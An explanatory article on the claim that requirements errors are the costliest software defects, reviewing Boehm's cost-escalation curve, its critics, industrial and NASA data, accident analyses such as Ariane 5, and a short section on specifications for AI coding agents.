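# Requirements errors as the costliest defects in software engineering

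## Requirements errors and what it means to call them the costliest

A requirements error is a mistake in what people ask software to do. It differs from a programming error because a programmer can correctly implement a mistaken requirement. Software engineers have long taught that requirements errors are the most expensive mistakes a project can make, especially when nobody notices them until the software is in use. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea that late fixes cost far more than early ones to 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. Many companies spend heavily on analysis before anyone writes code because of this idea. Critics point out that much of the data behind it is old or can no longer be checked.

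### Intent, specification and code

Intent is what the people responsible for the software want from it, whether or not they have written it down. A requirement is a statement of something the software must do, or a limit it must respect. The specification is the recorded set of requirements that the builder receives, and the code is what the builder writes from it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that intent has no authoritative recorded form, because anything written down is already part of the requirements and may misstate what the writer wanted.

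A project has a requirements error if the specification does not match the intent, and an implementation defect if the code does not match the specification. Testers mostly look for implementation defects. They compare the program's behaviour with the specification, so a program that correctly implements a bad specification passes. Acceptance tests, which decide whether delivered software counts as meeting its requirements, also miss the error when their author worked from the same faulty specification.

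For example, an online shop might need a rule for refunding cancelled orders. The owner wants customers who cancel before the parcel leaves the warehouse to get a full refund, including the delivery charge, by any reliable method. An analyst talks to the owner and writes the specification, and a programmer who has never met the owner writes the code. The analyst can fail in five ways, and each has a counterpart in which the analyst does the job properly but the programmer makes a mistake.

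| Kind of requirements error | What the analyst writes | Why it fails the owner | An implementation defect in the same feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Refund the price of the goods." | The owner wants customers to get the delivery charge back too. | The rule includes the delivery charge, but the code adds up only the goods. |
| Missing | Nothing about orders paid partly by gift card. | The programmer guesses, or never thinks of the case. | The rule returns the gift-card share to the gift card, but the code sends it all to the bank card. |
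| Ambiguous | "Refund the full amount of the order." | "Full amount" may or may not cover delivery. | The rule names both sums, but the code rounds the total down. |
| Contradictory | "Refund every order cancelled before dispatch" and, pages later, "Never refund sale items." | No program can obey both for a sale item cancelled in time. | The rules agree that sale items qualify, but the code skips them. |
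| Too narrow | "Refund through the card company's instant service." | The owner would accept a bank transfer, and some customers did not pay by card. | The rule allows any reliable method, but the code handles only cards. |

### How the five kinds differ

Four of the five are the opposites of qualities engineers have wanted in specifications for decades. In its recommended practice for software requirements specifications, the engineering association IEEE (1998) called for them to be correct, complete, unambiguous and consistent. Under its strict definitions, a complete specification covers the software's response to every realizable class of input, including invalid input. An unambiguous one allows only one interpretation of each requirement, and a consistent one has no requirements that conflict with each other.

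A careful reader can find a contradiction with nothing but the document in hand. Ambiguity also leaves traces in the text, and *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a practical test for it: give the specification to two engineers, or two AI models, working independently, and see whether their programs behave the same way from the outside. If one refunds delivery charges and the other doesn't, the wording needs work. (Agreement proves less, since both may have made the same guess.)

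Wrong requirements are harder to spot, because nothing about "refund the price of the goods" looks odd. IEEE concedes that no tool or procedure ensures correctness, so somebody has to compare the text with a higher-level document or ask the customer. In one trial from *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), six of eight inspections caught at least three quarters of the omissions in a specification, but seven of the eight caught none of its incorrect facts. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers had lists of security needs to compare the text with, which probably made omissions easier to spot than usual.

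Short documents can also contain errors. *Object-oriented requirements* (Naumchev, 2019) checks six statements from an encyclopedia entry on the 24-hour clock against seven flaws that the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer catalogued in 1985. It finds an omission (most of the statements ignore seconds), a contradiction over whether midnight is 00:00 or 24:00, and an ambiguity about the undefined term "mid-day". Meyer's catalogue covers how understandable a text is, so it does not include requirements that are clear but wrong.

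It does have one for overspecification, which is text that describes a feature of a possible solution instead of the problem. This is close to the meaning of "too narrow" here, which describes a requirement, or a test standing in for one, that rules out acceptable solutions or covers only some of the cases that matter. IEEE advised that a specification should limit the range of valid designs without picking one.

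Real examples are easy to find in tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark built from real programming tasks, in which an AI model works from a written description and hidden tests check its solution. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks audited, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out, which for the solver is a missing requirement. OpenAI picked tasks that one of its models often failed, so the shares for the whole benchmark would presumably be lower.

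Missing requirements seem to be the most common kind of requirements error, at least among the problems people report. *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), an industrial case study, traced issue reports back to flaws in requirements. Of 79 statements linking a flaw to its effect, 53 concerned something missing, 11 inconsistency, 8 ambiguity and 4 incorrectness. Most of the 53 had surfaced as bugs (34) or absent features (13). This complicates any attempt to count costs, because a bug report may not identify a missing requirement as the cause. If the shop's staff report that a gift-card refund went to the wrong place, someone must work out whether the programmer ignored the rule or never had one.

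### When a defect arises and when somebody finds it

Software development goes through these phases in order: requirements, design, coding, testing of the parts separately and then together, and acceptance testing by the customer before the software goes into use. Many teams now work in short cycles, one feature at a time, but each feature still follows roughly the same order.

Every defect therefore has a phase when it was introduced and a phase when it was found. IEEE (2010), a standard for classifying software anomalies (inactive since March 2020), has organisations record the two separately, and its examples show why. In one, a reviewer notices that the requirements for a financial system give sums in thousands of dollars instead of millions. The error arises in the requirements phase, and the reviewer catches it before anyone builds on it. In another, a programmer leaves the password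 field off a login screen, and the company finds out when an employee cannot log in. In a third, a security system's battery dies without warning because the designers left out a low-battery alert that was in the requirements, though the defect looks like a missing requirement.

Back at the shop, suppose a colleague asks the analyst on the first afternoon what "full amount" covers. The repair is one sentence. If the question first comes up when a customer complains, someone must change the sentence, the code, the tests and the help page, then pay out the delivery charges that the shop owes. Say the early repair takes half an hour and the late one ten hours. The cost multiplier, which is the cost of fixing a defect in a late phase divided by the cost of fixing it in the phase where it arose, is then 20. (These figures are invented.)

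### Four claims in one sentence

"Requirements errors are the costliest defects" can mean any of the following:

1. Fixing one requirements error costs more than fixing one implementation defect.
2. All the requirements errors in a project together cost more than all its implementation defects.
3. A requirements error costs more to fix the later somebody finds it.
4. Requirements errors do the most harm once people are using the software.

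People easily confuse comparing kinds of defect with comparing the times at which defects are fixed. One popular claim makes both comparisons, holding that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix in production and the cheapest to fix early. Menzies and colleagues put this claim to software engineers in a survey, and gave researchers a separate statement that errors of any sort get more expensive with time. The 30 researchers who answered gave both statements a median agreement of four out of five.

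The delayed issue effect is the claim that a defect takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in the system. Its best-known illustration is a curve that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. The effect also applies to other defects, such as a coding defect that goes unnoticed for months. But requirements errors arise first, so they can remain through the most phases, and that delay alone might explain a high average cost per error.

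Some invented numbers show how cost per defect and total cost come apart. Suppose the shop's project log looks like this:

| Illustrative figures | Defects | Hours to fix each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Coding defects | 80 | 3 | 240 |

Each requirements error in this table costs more than three times as much as a coding defect, but coding defects take up more of the total budget. A manager can use the cost per defect to see which kind of mistake is most expensive, and the total for each kind to see where the hours went.

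The table also depends on who sorted the tickets. If ten of the 80 "coding defects", at three hours each, were really missing requirements misfiled as bugs, reclassifying them would bring the requirements errors to 230 hours and the coding defects to 210. This would reverse the ranking by total hours, even though the work done was the same. The average time per requirements error would also fall, to about 7.7 hours.

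The number of hours per defect depends partly on how the time is counted. Menzies and colleagues divide all the time a team spends in a review or test phase by the number of defects it removes there. A 30-hour test phase that removes ten defects therefore averages three hours per defect, while the same phase with two defects averages 15. They chose this method because it includes meetings and test runs that timing each repair would miss, and they accept that it exaggerates the hours per defect when defects are few and overheads are large.

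The table doesn't show how long the errors went undetected. The ten hours could be the same whether the team found them in the first week or the last, in which case requirements errors would be expensive without any delayed issue effect. Repair hours also don't measure harm. A coding error that pays every refund twice might take ten minutes to correct but cost the shop a month's profit, while a long repair to the gift-card rule might only save three customers a phone call. IEEE's 2010 standard records a defect's severity, the worst impact it could have or did have, separately from the phase in which it arose. In the standard's worked examples, the missing password field is rated critical, and the one requirements error, the mistaken money units, is rated major, one step lower. These examples illustrate how to fill in the form and are not evidence about defects in general.

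### Why this matters to people who use coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Someone who uses one has to decide whether to spend their time on the specification beforehand or on checking the code afterwards. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites an industry report's claim that faster code generation moves the bottleneck to specification and verification. *WiseSpec* (2026) calls the quality of task requirements a fundamental bottleneck for agents working on whole code repositories. Its system, which concentrates on the requirements, beat the methods it was compared with, but this improvement does not measure how much bad requirements cost.

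Part of the concern about requirements errors is whether anyone will notice them. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) argues that an experienced developer may question a contradictory requirement and ask for clarification, whereas an AI system may turn it into plausible software. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Sometimes asking wouldn't help, because the owner doesn't yet know the requirement. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a business that realises it wants a human to approve large refunds only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure one.

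Delegation can also add another point at which a requirement can be misread. A planner, human or AI, may split the refund feature into subgoals, specify each one, and hand it to an agent. If the planner misreads "full amount" as the price of the goods alone, one agent writes code that withholds the delivery charge, another writes tests that expect the code to withhold it, and every test passes despite the error.

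## The case that errors found late cost many times more to fix

The delayed issue effect is the claim that "the longer you wait to detect and correct an error, the more it costs", as Boehm put it in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983). Boehm, who worked at the defence contractor TRW, made the claim in 1976 and plotted it as a curve in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Supporters think late repairs cost so much because somebody has to undo work that several people did correctly. If a shop's software is built and tested against the wrong refund rule, for example, every test can pass, and the shop will probably hear about the error from its customers.

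Boehm meant errors of any kind. Robert Glass, a writer on software engineering, made a narrower claim in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2002), a numbered list of what he took to be truths about the field. Fact 24 is that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix during production, when the software is already in use. Fact 25 is that missing requirements are the hardest to correct. Glass called Fact 24 "really just common sense", but in his column *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering* he invited readers to debate which of his facts are true. Practitioners seem to agree with Fact 24. In the survey by Menzies and colleagues, it was the only one of eleven such laws to which professional engineers gave a median agreement of five out of five, although only 16 people rated it.

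### How one wrong sentence spreads

The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, describes a project as a few large early decisions and many smaller ones that depend on them. Changing one sentence in a specification can require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation. Boehm adds the design and the training material to the list, and notes that the team must retest whatever it reworks.

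The shop's rule "Refund the price of the goods" leaves out the delivery charge, which the owner also wants to refund. On the afternoon the analyst writes the rule, fixing it means changing one sentence. Everyone after the analyst follows the rule correctly, so the omission spreads. By the following week, a designer has given each order record a single refundable amount, the price of the goods. A programmer builds the refund code around that amount, and colleagues use it for the cancellation email and the monthly accounts. A tester writes tests that expect the same amount. The help page repeats the rule, and the telephone staff learn it in training.

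After launch, developers have to find every part of the system that depends on the faulty requirement. Many parts don't refer to it explicitly. The accounts report, for example, may just add up a column. The developers then have to change each part in the right sequence, because the code can't refund a delivery charge that the order record doesn't store. Testing comes last and may take longest. Tests written for the old requirement now fail on correct code, so the tester has to rewrite them, and also rerun the tests for features that worked before in case the repair broke one.

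Delay adds other costs. Boehm writes that on large projects, a specification is easy to change until it passes a formal review, after which representatives of everyone concerned must approve each change. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, also observes that once a system is in operation, however unsuitable, people develop their own ways of making up for its deficiencies. The shop's telephone staff, for example, might have started sending vouchers to customers who complained about the delivery charge. The corrected program would then pay those customers twice until somebody told the staff to stop.

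Parts of a program also come to depend on each other more over time. McConnell illustrates this with a design shortcut rather than a requirements error. A team that believes it is 30 days from shipping attaches its printing feature to the code that draws the screen. Three months later, the product still hasn't shipped, the people trying it out dislike the printing, and separating the two features has become slow and risky because the code written since then relies on the shortcut.

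This applies to any early mistake, but most of all to requirements errors, since they come first. *Software Development's Defect Cost Increase* (2023), a poster from McConnell's company Construx, makes this point by describing defects as contaminating the work that follows them. A coding defect can also contaminate later work, but less work follows it.

Another reason requirements errors last so long, according to Boehm, is that many are ambiguities that look definite. A customer and a designer can both agree to a specification that asks for "real-time response to status queries" while one has two seconds in mind and the other two minutes. Boehm recommends writing requirements that a tester could check, with a separate limit in seconds or minutes for each type of query. This takes hard thinking early on, and he suspects teams put it off partly because starting to code gives an illusion of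 rapid progress.

McConnell argues that working in short cycles reduces the extra cost of fixing errors late but doesn't eliminate it. He is responding to the objection that modern teams work this way and so never build up much dependent work. He accepts that frequent delivery helps, because users see a mistake before much else depends on it, but says that code, tests and manuals depend on the requirements however a team divides up the work. A little evidence supports him, though it is anecdotal and the exact figures are not available. Menzies and colleagues cite Elssamadisy and Schalliol's account of a 50-person, three-year project that used Extreme Programming, a method built around short cycles. Rework became more and more expensive as the program grew to half a million lines.

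### Boehm's curve and the figures that followed

Boehm's chart plots the relative cost of a fix against the phases of a project, from requirements to operation. In the version in Berry's course slides, *Programming During RE* (2022), the vertical scale runs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100. A straight diagonal line on this scale means that the cost multiplies by a similar factor from one phase to the next.

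The data came from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. TRW's data came from a survey, and the chart shows its median. IBM's came from Michael Fagan's study of inspections, in which colleagues check a design or a piece of code for errors. Boehm thought the study fairly well controlled, and reports that inspections saved 23% of programmers' time during coding and cut errors in operation by 38%. That result directly supports early checking, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

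The curve is hard to interpret. Its horizontal axis shows the phase in which an error was found and corrected, but not the phase in which it arose. An error fixed during operation might come from a requirement written three years earlier or from code written in the last month of development. Menzies and colleagues add that the figures come from large systems of the 1970s and that the individual data points are unpublished. They could not tell whether "cost" in the TRW and GTE figures meant working hours or money.

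Boehm combined the curve with the observation that people make most errors before coding begins. On large projects at TRW and IBM, requirements and design errors together outnumbered coding errors. In one TRW command-and-control system, design errors were more common than coding errors in eight of thirteen categories, including the user interface and the handling of tapes and disks. Coding errors predominated in only two, computation and indexing. The breakdown did not count requirements errors separately. If early errors are both more numerous and more expensive to fix late, they should account for most of a project's total repair cost.

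The range of 50 to 200 times comes from a 1988 article by Boehm and Philip Papaccio. McConnell calls it the highest ratio he has seen in print and applies it to requirements defects that reach the field. In *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, he applies it more broadly, to errors in requirements or architecture. His own rule of thumb is 10 to 100 times for early defects in general. According to the Construx poster, organisations cut rework costs by 90–99% when they remove requirements and architecture errors before detailed construction, which implies that late repairs cost 10 to 100 times as much.

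A white paper from IBM, drawing on the GTE, TRW and IBM studies, shows one way to arrive at 200. It sets the cost of finding and repairing an error at 0.1 to 0.2 during requirements, 1 during coding and 20 during maintenance. Repairs during maintenance therefore cost 100 to 200 times as much as repairs during requirements, and the white paper advertises savings of "as much as" 200 to 1. Berry's slides include a chart by Steve Schach that puts the cost at 1 for requirements, 10 for coding and 200 for maintenance. Its increases are also tenfold and then twentyfold, so the two charts probably share sources and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

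Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that finding and fixing a software problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design. They refer to any software problem, but the comparison only makes sense for errors in requirements or design, because coding errors don't exist until the code is written.

### What the later reports measured

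The most useful inventory of this evidence comes from critics of the claim, Menzies and colleagues, whose own study of 171 projects found no such effect. They searched for every source that rested on real project data. Besides Boehm's four, they found a 1995 report by Baziuk on the telecoms company Nortel and a 1998 report by Willis and colleagues on Hughes Aircraft, among others. They also describe work by Shull and colleagues (2002), who surveyed the literature and held online workshops in which people from Toshiba and IBM gave their companies' ratios. The NASA figures come from *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004).

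| Source | What it compared | Reported increase | Errors covered | Can outsiders inspect the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's curve (TRW, IBM, GTE, Bell Labs) | Cost of a fix, by the phase in which somebody found the error | Up to about 100 times | Any | No |
| Nortel (1995) | Patching software in the field against fixing it in system test | Exponential | Any | No |
| Hughes Aircraft (1998) | Effort to fix over 66,000 defects, by phase of origin and phase of removal | 10 times for a requirements defect that lasts until system test | All, with requirements defects separate | Only summary tables, partly illegible |
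| Toshiba (2002) | Early fixes against fixes after delivery, on large projects | 137 times | Any | No, only the ratio |
| IBM (2002) | Early fixes against fixes after delivery, on large projects | 117 times | Any | No, only the ratio |
| NASA (2004) | Estimated repair costs in systems of hardware and software | 29 to more than 1,500 times by operation | Requirements errors | Only the resulting multipliers |

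The Toshiba and IBM ratios reached Shull and colleagues through workshop participants, and without the raw data nobody can check which projects the companies chose or how they counted hours. This limits how strongly the ratios can support Boehm's hundredfold figure, though they appear to match it closely. The Nortel comparison starts at system test, so it doesn't measure how much cheaper a repair would have been during requirements.

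Hughes Aircraft probably has the best evidence in the table, because the company recorded both the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which it was removed, and a true cost multiplier needs both. The tenfold figure for requirements defects is McConnell's reading of the report, and he took it as a sign that the effect persisted in the late 1990s. The figure only covers repairs up to system test, before any customer has the software, so it doesn't contradict the higher ratios for repairs in the field. Menzies and colleagues instead conclude from the same tables that costs need not rise exponentially, or even at every phase.

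They also list Reifer's 2007 survey of 19 organisations with the top rating on a standard scale of process maturity. Reifer confirmed the exponential increase, but apparently relied on what the organisations said about themselves rather than on repair records.

Stecklein and colleagues address requirements errors specifically, and their study contains the largest multiplier of all. They examined how fast the cost of fixing errors rises in systems such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They set the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 and used three methods to estimate the cost in later phases. *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, an article from the embedded-systems company iSYSTEM, reproduces the results.

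| Phase of repair | Method 1: finished project | Method 2: aircraft | Method 3: model of a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
| Operation | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

For the first method, the researchers calculated the cost of a correction from the cost of each phase of a finished project. The result grows by five to eight units a phase, which is close to a straight line and nothing like Boehm's curve. For the second, they examined only the hardware errors in an aircraft programme that had lasted twenty years. The third is a computer model of a hypothetical satellite. Its figure of 1,615 is high largely because people rarely repair satellites in orbit, and the same model gives only 28 for a repair during testing.

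If iSYSTEM's account is right, none of the three methods timed the repair of individual software requirements errors, so the upper end of NASA's range shouldn't be applied to ordinary software such as an online shop, which can release a new version the same day. The lower figures are more informative. By all three methods, which were quite different, a repair during testing cost more than 20 times as much as one during requirements. This is decent support for the delayed issue effect in large projects that combine hardware with software.

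The Ferreira model, reviewed in a set of slides from the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering, gives similar results for changes to requirements, which are not always errors. The model is a simulation that uses survey data from 232 projects, and in it a change has progressively more impact once design begins. More than 78% of the respondents had seen requirements change during the project, and these changes made the software 32% larger on average. The simulation mostly shows what follows if the survey answers and the assumed links between them are right.

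### Where supporters expect a flatter curve

Supporters of the claim have never held that one multiplier fits every project. Boehm's chart has a second, flatter line for smaller projects, which TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) describes as an addition to the 1976 original. By 2001, Boehm and Basili put the ratio for small, non-critical systems closer to 5 to 1, which was one reason they had added "often" to their hundredfold claim. They concluded that teams can build such systems more efficiently by working less formally and prototyping continuously, as long as they still try to get things right early.

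Similarly, according to *Economic Value of Systems Engineering*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, small projects can quickly make up for neglected early work, while very large ones incur extremely large penalties. This makes sense because a wrong requirement costs more to fix when more things depend on it, and fewer things depend on each requirement in a small program.

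How much longer a defect takes to fix late in a project also seems to depend on how much harm it can do. Shull and colleagues reported that certain classes of non-critical defect at NASA's Johnson Space Center took 1.2 hours to fix on average early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. That is an increase of only a quarter, in an organisation that builds some of the most demanding software there is. The same publication therefore contains ratios of both 137 and 1.25. They come from different kinds of defect and different organisations, and quoting only one of them leaves out something important.

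The hardest case to explain by size alone is CCPDS-R, a missile-defence system of about a million lines that Walker Royce described in a 1998 book. According to Menzies and colleagues, the cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing, although Boehm's curve would predict a steep rise for such a large, safety-critical system. They also report that design changes took about twice the effort of changes to code or tests. Boehm attributed the slow rise to a process that removed the main architectural risks early. He and Basili explain that good architecture keeps most fixes inside small, self-contained modules.

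Royce's project supports the mechanism but weakens the case for the headline number. If the shop's designer puts the refund calculation in one place, and the email and the accounts both use it, a change to the rule stays small however late it comes. This only works for the kinds of change the designer prepared for. An overlooked requirement to trade in several currencies would still affect every price in the system. Royce's figures also concern changes to design, code and tests, so they don't show how much a requirements error would have cost on the same project.

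The way a team works can also make errors quicker to fix. Boehm and Basili cite NASA's experience with Cleanroom, a development method that aims to prevent defects. Only 5% of fixes took more than an hour under Cleanroom, compared with more than 60% under the standard process. Boehm and Basili don't break these fixes down by phase or by kind of error.

Boehm also wrote in 1979 that freezing the specification at the start generally does not work, because requirements are too volatile. He cited IBM's Santa Teresa laboratory, where a quarter of the average project's requirements changed during development, even though IBM set them itself. Boehm and Basili later warned against classing all such changes as avoidable defects, since some requirements only emerge when people try a prototype. This makes the multiplier harder to apply, because if the shop's owner first thinks of gift cards after seeing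 a trial version, there was no cheaper early repair to compare with the late one.

Early checks can be very cheap. Boehm reports that an automated tool at TRW compared the stated inputs and outputs of 186 modules and found more than 50 significant inconsistencies for less than $30 of computer time. The tool checked the design, and the $30 excludes the cost of the staff who prepared the data. For reviews by people, McConnell quotes a rule of thumb from the consultant Capers Jones that each hour of early technical review saves three to ten hours of repair.

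Whether a review saves the shop time depends on which multiplier applies there. Suppose, as before, that an early repair takes half an hour, and that a two-hour review of the specification catches one error. The review and the early repair together take two and a half hours. A late repair would take 50 hours with a multiplier of 100, and ten hours with a multiplier of 20. With Boehm and Basili's multiplier of 5, it would take two and a half hours, so the review would save no time.

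## The case that requirements errors cause the worst failures in use

Repair costs don't include the harm that software does before anyone corrects it. Supporters of the claim therefore also argue that requirements errors are common and cause a large share of the most serious accidents. This argument doesn't depend on Boehm's curve or any other cost multiplier. Most of the evidence comes from spacecraft, aircraft and industrial control systems, because investigators in those fields write detailed reports.

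### Software that works as specified

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, is the best-known proponent of this view. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examines a handful of losses from the 1990s and argues that the software in almost all such accidents behaved as designed, but the designed behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole.

*What Went Wrong?*, a book about industrial accidents, gives a simple example that involves no software in its chapter on control systems. A plant used its ordinary water supply for firefighting, and an alarm sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Somebody shut off the water by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm didn't sound. A more reliable pressure gauge wouldn't have helped, because the alarm was specified to detect low pressure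 when its designers wanted to know whether water was available.

Testing may explain why requirements errors are prominent among the causes of accidents. Teams that build safety-critical systems test them heavily against the specification, which should remove most implementation defects but leave many requirements errors in place. If so, requirements errors could cause most of the accidents even if programmers made more mistakes than analysts did. They should then cause a smaller share of the failures in software that gets little testing, such as the software for a small online shop.

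Leveson also reports that investigators of several accidents blamed the software without examining how it was developed. Their reports can show that a program did something unsafe, but not whether an analyst or a programmer made the mistake.

### Dangerous errors in Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, tested whether dangerous errors have different origins from ordinary ones. Lutz examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 209 (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, then the human mistake that led to it, and then the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

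About half the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which a function existed but didn't follow the functional requirements. Others were omitted operations, such as a check that incoming data made sense, or faults in how the software interacted with other components. In a fourth group, mostly wrong values in conditions or limits, 73% of the errors were safety-related, compared with 54% of the whole sample.

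Lutz traced most behavioural faults to people failing to recognise or understand a requirement, even though such faults sound like implementation defects. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related behavioural faults. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to start with inadequate requirements, while other errors more often start in design.

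This comparison within the same two projects is the study's great strength, since most accident studies have no harmless errors to compare with. However, the share due to requirements errors is smaller than it first appears, because Lutz's category includes cases where a programmer misread a clear and correct requirement, which are implementation defects. The errors also surfaced in testing, so their "catastrophic" effects are judgements about what could have happened.

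### Counting accidents by cause

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44%. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. These figures are from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The 2003 edition of HSE's *Out of control* keeps the analysis from the 1995 first edition, and a 2024 trade article, *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems*, still counts it among the most cited publications in its field.

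The 44% is 15 of only 34 incidents. The lead over design and implementation is still fairly robust, because five of the 15 would have to move to design and implementation to make the two categories equal. But control systems include valves, sensors and wiring as well as software. HSE also uses the incidents to show that obvious defects could have been prevented, so it probably picked instructive ones.

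People have exaggerated the result. The tutorial *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* cites the 44% as evidence that "most accidents are caused by poor requirements", although 44% is less than half. It also quotes Safeware Engineering's stronger claim that almost all software-related accidents of the previous 20 years stemmed from flaws in requirements specifications. That claim comes from a paper about SpecTRM, the company's own specification tool.

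A larger and more recent collection gives mixed evidence. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop, who works at NASA, judged that adding code could have averted 22 of them (40%), a group that includes missing requirements. Only ten were ordinary programming or computer-science errors. Most of the rest involved faulty logic, wrong data or mistaken commands.

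The fatal incidents don't follow this pattern. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people, and Prokop classes two of these as missing code, three as programming errors and two as neither. The two missing-code cases are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which count as one incident, and the crash of a Red Wings airliner in 2012. Together they account for 351 of the 403 deaths in his table, 346 of them on the 737 MAX. Missing code therefore looks like the worst cause by number of deaths, almost entirely because of the 737 MAX, but not by number of fatal incidents.

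### 588 requirements errors at Bosch

Accident records can't show how often requirements errors occur in ordinary development. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski analysed all 588 requirements errors that a team at Bosch reported over 4.5 years. The team of about 50 people was developing a voltage converter for a mild hybrid car. By the end, the project had around 2,000 system requirements, and at least 30 team members depended on them directly in their work.

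Reviewers caught 509 of the errors before the end of the requirements phase. For the 79 they missed, the team recorded the hours it took to fix each error and its consequences. The researchers classified each error by which of the IEEE's qualities the requirement lacked.

| Kind of error | Caught in requirements review | Found later | Share found later | Average hours to fix a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
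| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 15% | 12 |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 12% | 17 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 15% | 11 |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 29% | 29 |
| Other (such as hard to trace or modify) | 136 | 14 | 9% | 3–6 |

Incorrect and incomplete requirements made up 61% of the total, and many were mundane. In seven cases, engineers had entered plausible placeholder values to run a test before the hardware data arrived, and nobody replaced them. A requirement for the cooling fan lacked a note that it applied only to converters with a fan. Seven of the incorrect requirements that got past review had the wrong sign or comparison, such as "less than" instead of "greater than".

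Contradictions were rare but took the most work to fix, and they escaped review about twice as often as incorrect requirements did. The worst took 86 hours to fix and was found only in system testing. It involved 16 requirements, spread across several documents, that set interacting conditions for error signals. Contradictions are much harder to spot by reading in a text of 2,000 requirements, and Langenfeld and colleagues recommend automated tools.

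Multiplying the averages by the number of late errors changes the ranking. Incorrect requirements then account for roughly 360 hours of the team's time, incomplete ones for about 320 and contradictions for about 260.

The late errors also took longer to fix the later they appeared. Fixes took an average of about 3 hours for errors found during further work on the requirements, 20 hours for those found in system testing and 23 hours for those found in tests on the vehicle. Errors found in testing therefore took about seven times as long to fix, though this estimate is based on a small number of reports.

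The study has no figures for implementation defects, so it can't show that requirements errors were worse. The converter was also still six months from production, so none of these errors had harmed a customer. The study does show that a careful team, with a test engineer in every requirements review, still made hundreds of requirements errors and missed about one in seven.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

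On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Writers on software often cite the failure as a requirements error, and the Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how it happened.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement. Their software came from the earlier Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the system before lift-off and had no use afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16-bit format the program was converting it to, and the program had no protection against this overflow.

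The overflow raised an exception, a signal that an operation has failed. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so it did. The backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then received diagnostic data, used them as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system went off.

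At least five labels fit this accident.

| Possible label | What people did | What would probably have saved the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Left the conversion unprotected | Handling the overflow in the code |
| Wrong requirement | Specified a shutdown after any exception | Sending best estimates instead |
| Outdated requirement | Kept the alignment running after lift-off | Stopping it at lift-off |
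| Missing requirement | Left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification | Checking the software against that trajectory |
| Inadequate testing | Never ran the system on a realistic simulated flight | Running that test |

Engineers deliberately left unprotected the variable whose overflow caused the Ariane 5 failure. They had protected four of seven similar variables but not the other three, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed that those three could not grow too large, which was a reasonable belief for Ariane 4. SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* nevertheless puts the programming error in its headline, and Prokop also classes the accident as a programming error, not as missing code.

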